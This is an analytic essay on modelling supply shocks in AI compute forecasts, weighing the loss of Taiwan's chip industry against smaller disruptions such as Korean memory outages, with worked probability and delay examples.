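The delays estimated so far range from half a day for a strike to eight months for a year without Korean memory exports. Losing Taiwan's chip industry would cause years of delay. For most purposes, a timeline model should give Taiwan its own term and account for nearly all smaller shocks with a slight cut to compute growth. Only a few other events are worth simulating separately.

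### Three ways to put shocks into a model

The simplest option is to widen the uncertainty on compute growth, which requires no list of events. Suppose a model has compute growing 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 2 to 3. The forecaster could lower the bottom of the range to 1.9 and reduce the central value a little. But this spreads the effect evenly over the years, while a real disruption arrives suddenly and often fades. Widening the range at both ends would also make very fast growth more likely, which is not an effect of disruptions such as factory fires.

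The second option is to simulate separate random shocks. Each quarter, a program randomly draws which kinds of event happen. It cuts the supply of any affected part, works out accelerator output from the scarcest part and adds the new chips to installed compute. Thousands of runs give a range of dates for reaching each level of compute. A simulation can show what happens when shocks overlap, but it needs many guesses. Each kind of event needs a yearly probability, a size, a duration and an allowance for replacement supply, so five kinds need twenty numbers.

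The third option is to model only one catastrophe. The forecaster keeps the smooth compute path and adds a small yearly chance that it collapses. This takes only two numbers and captures most of the risk of a very long delay, but it barely changes the median forecast, so a reader who looks only at the median will miss that risk.

### How much compute the loss of Taiwan would remove

Dylan Patel estimates that if Taiwan were lost, Intel and Samsung together might make 10 to 20 gigawatts of chips a year. Without the loss, Patel expects the industry to be making hundreds of gigawatts a year by the end of the decade. Chips already in data centres would keep working if Taiwan were lost.

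Suppose the world has 100 gigawatts of AI chips when Taiwan's fabs stop, and had planned to add 100, 150 and 200 gigawatts over the next three years. If it adds only 15 gigawatts a year instead, it will have 145 gigawatts after three years rather than 550. The original plan would have reached 145 after about five months, so compute would be roughly two and a half years behind schedule. If owners also retired a fifth of their chips each year, installed compute would fall to 88 gigawatts and the delay would be more than three years.

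Replacing Taiwan's fabs would be slow. Dwarkesh Patel asked whether flying TSMC's process engineers out during a blockade would remove much of the risk. Dylan Patel answered that the engineers would still have to rebuild the capacity somewhere such as Arizona, which would take a long time. Chipmaking tools also contain chips made in Taiwan, so the loss would slow production of the tools needed to rebuild the capacity. Dylan Patel also expected the world economy to shrink, which would probably cut investment in AI.

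The estimate of 10 to 20 gigawatts was made offhand at the end of an interview. It could be too high, because much of Micron's HBM and many substrates also come from Taiwan, or too low if TSMC's American fabs keep running, since Patel mentioned only Intel and Samsung.

A crisis over Taiwan could also be much smaller than the loss of its fabs. The German Marshall Fund's *If China Attacks Taiwan* sets out scenarios for 2026 to 2030 that range from a minor conflict to a major war. In the mildest, China tries to quarantine Taiwan's main ports for several weeks, and American warships escort merchant ships through without incident. If the fabs kept running during a quarantine like that, most of the chips would be delayed, not lost.

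Energy shortages could make a quarantine worse. The defence intelligence company Janes reports that a Chinese exercise in April 2025 used mock-ups of Taiwanese infrastructure as targets, including the main store of liquefied natural gas in Kaohsiung. A forecaster should model a short quarantine as one of the small shocks, and count only events that stop production for a year or more as the catastrophic loss of Taiwan.

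### How likely is it?

US officials think a Chinese invasion of Taiwan before 2028 is increasingly unlikely, according to *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. An anti-corruption campaign has delayed China's military preparations, and Beijing wants to see who wins Taiwan's 2028 election. The officials expect the risk to rise from 2028 if the Democratic Progressive Party, which champions Taiwan's separate identity, wins again.

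Published forecasts differ widely. The crowd on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* page gave a 1 percent chance that China would invade, blockade or attack Taiwan's main island in the six months from November 2025. That month, Metaculus forecasters gave a 10 percent chance of invasion by 2028, in response to casens (2022), *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* Metaculus had already closed the 2025 part of that question, so "by 2028" seems to mean before 2028 begins. In about May 2026, traders on Manifold's *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan before 2030?* put the chance at 32 percent.

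The last column converts each forecast to a yearly rate, assuming the same chance every year.

| Forecast | Event | Probability | Rough chance per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Invasion, blockade or attack within six months | 1% | 2% |
| casens's question | Full-scale invasion before 2028 | 10% | 5% |
| Janes, spring 2025 | Large-scale invasion within 6 to 12 months | 7% | 7–14% |
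| Manifold | Full-scale invasion before 2030 | 32% | 10% |
| Related Metaculus question | Full blockade before 2030 | 40% | 12% |

The Manifold invasion market settles according to the Metaculus question, so the two forecasts concern the same event. They can both be right only if the risk in 2028 and 2029 is about 13 percent a year, well above the rate before then. That would fit the officials' view, although the two crowds may disagree.

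None of these numbers is the probability of losing Taiwan's chips. An invasion would probably stop production, but a blockade might not last long enough to do so. The example below uses 2 percent a year, near the bottom of the range. A forecaster who takes the officials' timing seriously could instead use 1 percent for 2027 and 5 percent for each year after that, which comes to 19 percent over five years.

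Some writers have picked a date for the loss of Taiwan instead of assigning it a yearly probability. One forum post, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, considered the destruction of Taiwan in March or November 2026. It assumed that the world's compute production grows 2.25-fold a year and AI's share of it 1.5-fold, so production for AI grows about 3.4-fold. At that rate, AI companies' compute would more than double in the eight months between the two dates. The March date passed without a war. With a yearly probability, a forecast doesn't depend on one date, and the model can still capture how much the timing matters.

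The loss of Taiwan could also change who leads in AI, which a forecast of total world compute would not show. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027*, a forum post from 2026, describes a possible war over Taiwan alongside those in Ukraine and Iran. One commenter wanted the compute forecast behind *AI 2027* revised for such a case, because the United States could lose its lead over China. Neither country would then have a lead to give up if it needed to slow down and fix a dangerous AI system. Another commenter expected lost trade, cyberattacks and damaged power grids to slow both countries.

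### A five-year example

This illustrative example has four kinds of small shock, which could be disruptions to Korean memory, packaging, EUV tools and materials. Each has a 10 percent chance of happening in any year and delays AI by one month each time it does. The delays add up and never shrink. The loss of Taiwan has a 2 percent chance each year, can happen only once and delays AI by three years.

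Four kinds of shock, each with a 10 percent chance of occurring per year, produce two shocks on average over five years. If a catastrophe has a 2 percent chance of occurring per year, the chance of at least one in five years is 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6 percent. Multiplying that by a 36-month delay gives a mean delay of 3.5 months.

| What the model includes | Mean delay | Median delay | Average delay in the worst tenth of cases |
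|---|---|---|---|
| Small shocks only | 2 months | 2 months | 4.6 months |
| Catastrophe only | 3.5 months | None | 35 months |
| Both | 5.5 months | 2 months | 37 months |

Small shocks therefore set the median, and the catastrophe accounts for nearly all of the worst cases. The 90th percentile, a common measure of risk, would hide the catastrophe because its probability is slightly below 10 percent, which makes the 90th percentile of the catastrophe-only model zero. The 95th percentile or the average of the worst tenth would reflect the risk.

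The choice of probability for Taiwan matters more than anything assumed about the small shocks:

| Yearly chance of the catastrophe | Chance within five years | Added to the mean | Added to the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 3.5 months | None |
| 5% | 23% | 8.1 months | None |
| 10% | 41% | 14.7 months | None |

Raising the yearly chance of losing Taiwan from 2 to 5 percent adds 4.6 months to the mean delay, more than twice the combined effect of all four small shocks. At about 13 percent a year, that loss would become more likely than not within five years, and the median delay would jump from zero to three years.

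The two-month delay from small shocks is probably an overestimate, because the lag after most accidents shrinks as installed compute grows. With compute growing 2.5-fold a year, the average delay remaining at the end of the five years is about 13 days. The full two months would apply if each shock permanently set back the growth of compute.

### Why a cheap part can matter so much

Economists often estimate the damage from a disruption by the size of the industry it hits. A theorem Charles Hulten published in 1978 supports this by showing that, in an efficient economy, a small change in one producer's productivity changes total output in proportion to that producer's sales as a share of GDP.

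*The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) shows that the rule can fail badly for larger shocks. Walmart and electricity generation each have sales of about 4 percent of US GDP, but losing much of the electricity supply would clearly do far more harm. Other industries need electricity and cannot easily replace it, so it becomes more valuable as it becomes scarcer. Allowing for this effect raised the paper's estimate of the damage from the 1970s oil shocks from 0.23 to 0.61 percent of world output.

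The partial-substitution formula used earlier for HBM can illustrate this for an input that makes up 4 percent of costs. The example uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.2, which Boehm and colleagues estimated for materials after the 2011 earthquake.

| Cut in the input | Output lost, judging by cost share alone | Output lost with little substitution |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 11% |
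| 75% | 5.4% | 45% |

When other inputs can partly replace the one in short supply, a small cut reduces output by roughly the size of the cut multiplied by that input's share of costs. This estimate becomes misleading as the cut grows. If the elasticity of substitution is zero, it fails even for small cuts, because losing 10 percent of the limiting input reduces output by 10 percent, however cheap that input is. Chip factories, for example, could lose a lot of output without helium, although it makes up a tiny share of their costs.

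A shortfall in such an input lowers output by more than an equal surplus raises it. With HBM at 60 percent of component costs and the same elasticity, 30 percent more HBM raises accelerator output by 13 percent, while 30 percent less lowers it by 23 percent. If the two are equally likely, average output falls by 5 percent. A forecaster who widens the range of compute growth equally in both directions should therefore also lower the central estimate, because widening alone leaves out this loss.

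Baqaee and Farhi also point out that firms within an industry are usually good substitutes, which softens a loss at one firm. Substitution helps less with HBM, because accelerator designers must approve each supplier. Baqaee and Farhi's model describes whole economies with efficient markets, so applying it to accelerators is an analogy.

### When shocks coincide

Two simultaneous shocks can do more or less damage than two separate ones, depending on what they hit. Under the fixed recipe, losses of different parts overlap. If packaging and HBM are both limiting output and each loses 20 percent of its supply for the same three months, installed compute falls about 17 days behind. If the two shocks happened in different years, each would cause a delay of that length.

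Overlaps of this kind are rare if they happen only by chance. The four shocks in the example form six pairs, so if each shock lasts three months, the expected number of overlaps in five years is 6 × 5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.15. The average overlap would save about half a month, so overlaps would reduce the expected total delay by only about two days.

Shared fallbacks have the opposite effect. Suppose two Korean plants each make 10 percent of the world's HBM, and Micron can raise its output by at most 5 percent of world supply at any time. If the plants fail at different times, Micron fills half of each gap, so each failure reduces supply by 5 percent. If they fail together, supply falls by 15 percent, rather than the 10 percent given by adding the two separate losses.

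This also happens when the same users have to cut back to absorb two shocks. In the earlier case, data centres use half of all commodity DRAM, and other buyers will give up a fifth of theirs, or 10 percent of the total. Data centres then lose no DRAM if supply falls by 10 percent, or if it falls by another 10 percent a year later, after the first cut has ended. If both cuts happen at once, supply falls by 20 percent. The other buyers can absorb only half of that, so data centres lose 20 percent of their DRAM.

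One cause can also produce several shocks. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz, for example, threatened supplies of helium and electricity and, in Epoch AI's view, Gulf investment in AI.

A simulation can represent a shared cause by making some years worse than others. Suppose one year in five is bad on average, and each small shock has a 30 percent chance in a bad year and a 5 percent chance in other years, so the average is still 10 percent. If the delays simply add up, the mean and median delay over five years stay at two months, and the average of the worst tenth of outcomes rises only slightly, from 4.6 months to 5.1. Correlation matters mainly when the shocks rely on the same fallback, so a forecaster should put more effort into finding shared fallbacks than into estimating how often shocks coincide.

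The effect of the small shocks also depends on whether Taiwan is lost. Once Taiwan's fabs have stopped, a strike at a Korean memory plant hardly matters, because there would be few logic dies to go with the memory. Leaving out the small shocks after the loss of Taiwan shortens the mean delay in the example by about three days.

Other links affect the chance of losing Taiwan. *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* notes that missile defences had moved from South Korea to the Gulf because of the war with Iran, and suggests that a long war there would give China an opportunity. A US official's comments in The Straits Times suggest the opposite, at least for now. The official said China had learned from the wars in Iran and Ukraine that it would need to win quickly, and that its forces were not ready.

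AI progress could also raise the risk of a disaster in Taiwan. A Lawfare article argues that Chinese leaders might look for ways to slow American AI if they believed the United States was close to a breakthrough. A disaster would then be most likely in the simulations where AI is advancing fastest. A model that draws AI progress and the disaster independently would give too little weight to cases in which rapid progress suddenly stops. A simple correction is to let the yearly chance of a disaster rise with the simulated level of AI capability.

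### Shortages that lead to more supply

A shock can eventually raise compute above the original plan if it persuades companies to build more factories. Korean firms started making their own hydrogen fluoride after Japan's export controls, and Nvidia is paying suppliers to expand substrate production. Fear of a shock can be enough to bring investment forward. Elon Musk agreed to have robot chips made at Samsung's Texas factory, and Patel believes this was partly because of concern about Taiwan.

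New capacity takes years to arrive. Suppose the industry plans to add 100 gigawatts of chips in year one, 150 in year two and 200 in each of the next three years. A disruption removes 10 gigawatts in the first year, and the resulting investment raises annual production 5 percent above plan from the fourth year on. Installed compute stays 10 gigawatts below plan for three years, returns to plan at the end of the fourth and ends the fifth 10 gigawatts above it. A milestone due in year two comes later than planned, while one due after year five could come earlier.

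The later gain appears only if the extra capacity is in the part that limits output. More packaging lines add nothing if EUV machines are the limit in 2029. Investment can also overshoot, as it did when memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building fabs. A forecaster who includes the later gain should check that the planned path does not already contain the new factories.

### The case against separate terms

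Past growth already includes the effect of small shocks. Compute grew 2.5-fold a year through disruptions that included two Taiwanese earthquakes and a packaging shortage. A modeller who extends that trend and then subtracts a month for every possible small shock would count some of the effect twice.

The objection is strong, but it applies only to the kinds of shock that occurred while the trend was being measured. With the example's probabilities, there is a 28 percent chance (0.9^12) that three years would pass without any of the four shocks. A trend over three quiet years would contain no allowance for them. The adjustment for this is

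extra delay = years ahead × (expected shocks a year − shocks a year in the trend) × delay per shock

If the trend period had a single month-long delay in three years, and the forecaster expects 0.4 such delays a year from now on, the extra delay over five years is 5 × (0.4 − 0.33) × 1 month, or about ten days. Without subtracting the delays already in the trend, it would be 5 × 0.4 × 1 month, or two months.

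By Nomura's figures, Rubin's slow start cut the 2026 compute in Nvidia's NVL72 racks by about 11 percent. If the whole industry had lost the same share, installed compute would have been 27 days late at the end of the year. The data behind Epoch AI's growth estimate end before Nvidia booked any Rubin sales, so the estimate doesn't include this delay, and a forecaster who uses it could reasonably allow for one delay of that kind.

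Memory, packaging and logic were all scarce in late 2026, and suppliers had little spare capacity, so the same accident would reduce accelerator output by more now than it would have in 2024.

A second objection is that nobody knows the probabilities. Six materials scares are known from 1993 to 2026, or about one every five and a half years. Laplace's rule gives a chance of about one in eight that the next scare causes a serious loss. The yearly chance of a serious materials shock is then only about 2 percent. The list of scares is probably incomplete, but the example's 10 percent looks too high for materials.

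Leaving an event out is also a guess, because it sets the event's probability to zero. When probabilities are poorly known, it is better to try several. If raising the chance of each small shock from 2 to 20 percent hardly changes the results, the exact probability matters little and the modeller can drop the detail. Over that range, the four small shocks together cause a mean delay of 0.4 to 4 months over five years. For Taiwan, the plausible range of probabilities changes the mean delay by almost a year.

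The third objection is that small shocks disappear inside the uncertainty that forecasts already have. This is true for most forecasts of when AI will reach some capability. The two-month delay over five years is equivalent to compute growing 2.42-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, a difference too small to measure. The small shocks in the example have a standard deviation of about 1.3 months. If the forecast date has a standard deviation of 24 months, adding the shocks raises it to 24.04.

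Errors in the long-run growth rate matter much more. If compute grows 2.2-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, it is about eight months behind after five years. A modeller therefore gains more from estimating that rate better than from listing possible factory accidents.

Small shocks matter more over shorter planning horizons. A cloud company planning next year's purchases, or a government deciding how much helium to store, cannot average them over five years of growth.

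### A test for giving a shock its own term

A forecaster can test whether a shock needs its own term by running the model with and without it. If the probability of reaching the milestone by the date the user cares about changes by less than two percentage points, the shock does not need one. The two-point threshold is arbitrary, but few forecasters could defend a probability more precisely than that.

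Suppose a milestone has a 50 percent probability of arriving by a given date, and its arrival date is normally distributed with a standard deviation of two years. A 9.6 percent chance of a three-year delay from losing Taiwan lowers that probability by about 4 points. A lasting two-month delay from all the small shocks together lowers it by about 3 points, and a 13-day delay lowers it by less than 1. On these assumptions, the loss of Taiwan passes the test, but the small shocks pass only as a group and only if their delays never shrink.

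The table uses the delays calculated earlier for specific events. The probabilities are guesses, made only to show how the test works. The expected delay is the number of years times the yearly probability of the event times the delay it would cause.

| Event | Yearly chance, assumed | Delay if it happens | Expected delay over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-week strike at one Korean memory maker | 50% | Half a day | 1 day |
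| TSMC packaging site closes for two months | 3% | 14 days | 2 days |
| One Korean firm loses half its HBM lines for three months | 3% | 17 days | 3 days |
| All Korean HBM production stops for three months | 1% | 71 days | 4 days |
| Korean HBM exports stop for a year | 0.3% | 8 months | 4 days |
| Loss of Taiwan's chip industry | 2% | 3 years | 3.5 months |

The first five events add up to about two weeks. A forecaster could cover them by lowering forecast compute growth very slightly, after subtracting any part of the two weeks that the trend already includes. If the probabilities were three times as high, the total would still be only about six weeks.

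A shock that fails the test may still need its own term for two reasons. First, it might share a cause with a larger event. For example, a regional war that closed Taiwan might also completely halt Korean memory supply. The modeller could then add the Korean halt to some of the Taiwan cases, making the catastrophe longer or deeper, instead of simulating it as an independent accident. Second, the shock might do more damage as time passes, as a long halt in ASML's deliveries would. A forecast that ends in 2027 can leave out such a halt, but one that runs to 2030 should test it over the full period.

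The threshold should also depend on the quantity being forecast. A three-month halt in Korean HBM production delays installed compute by only 71 days but removes about 20 percent of a year's accelerators. A forecast of Nvidia's sales for one year, or of the number of chips a new data centre will receive, should therefore include that event separately even if it has only a 1 percent chance of happening.
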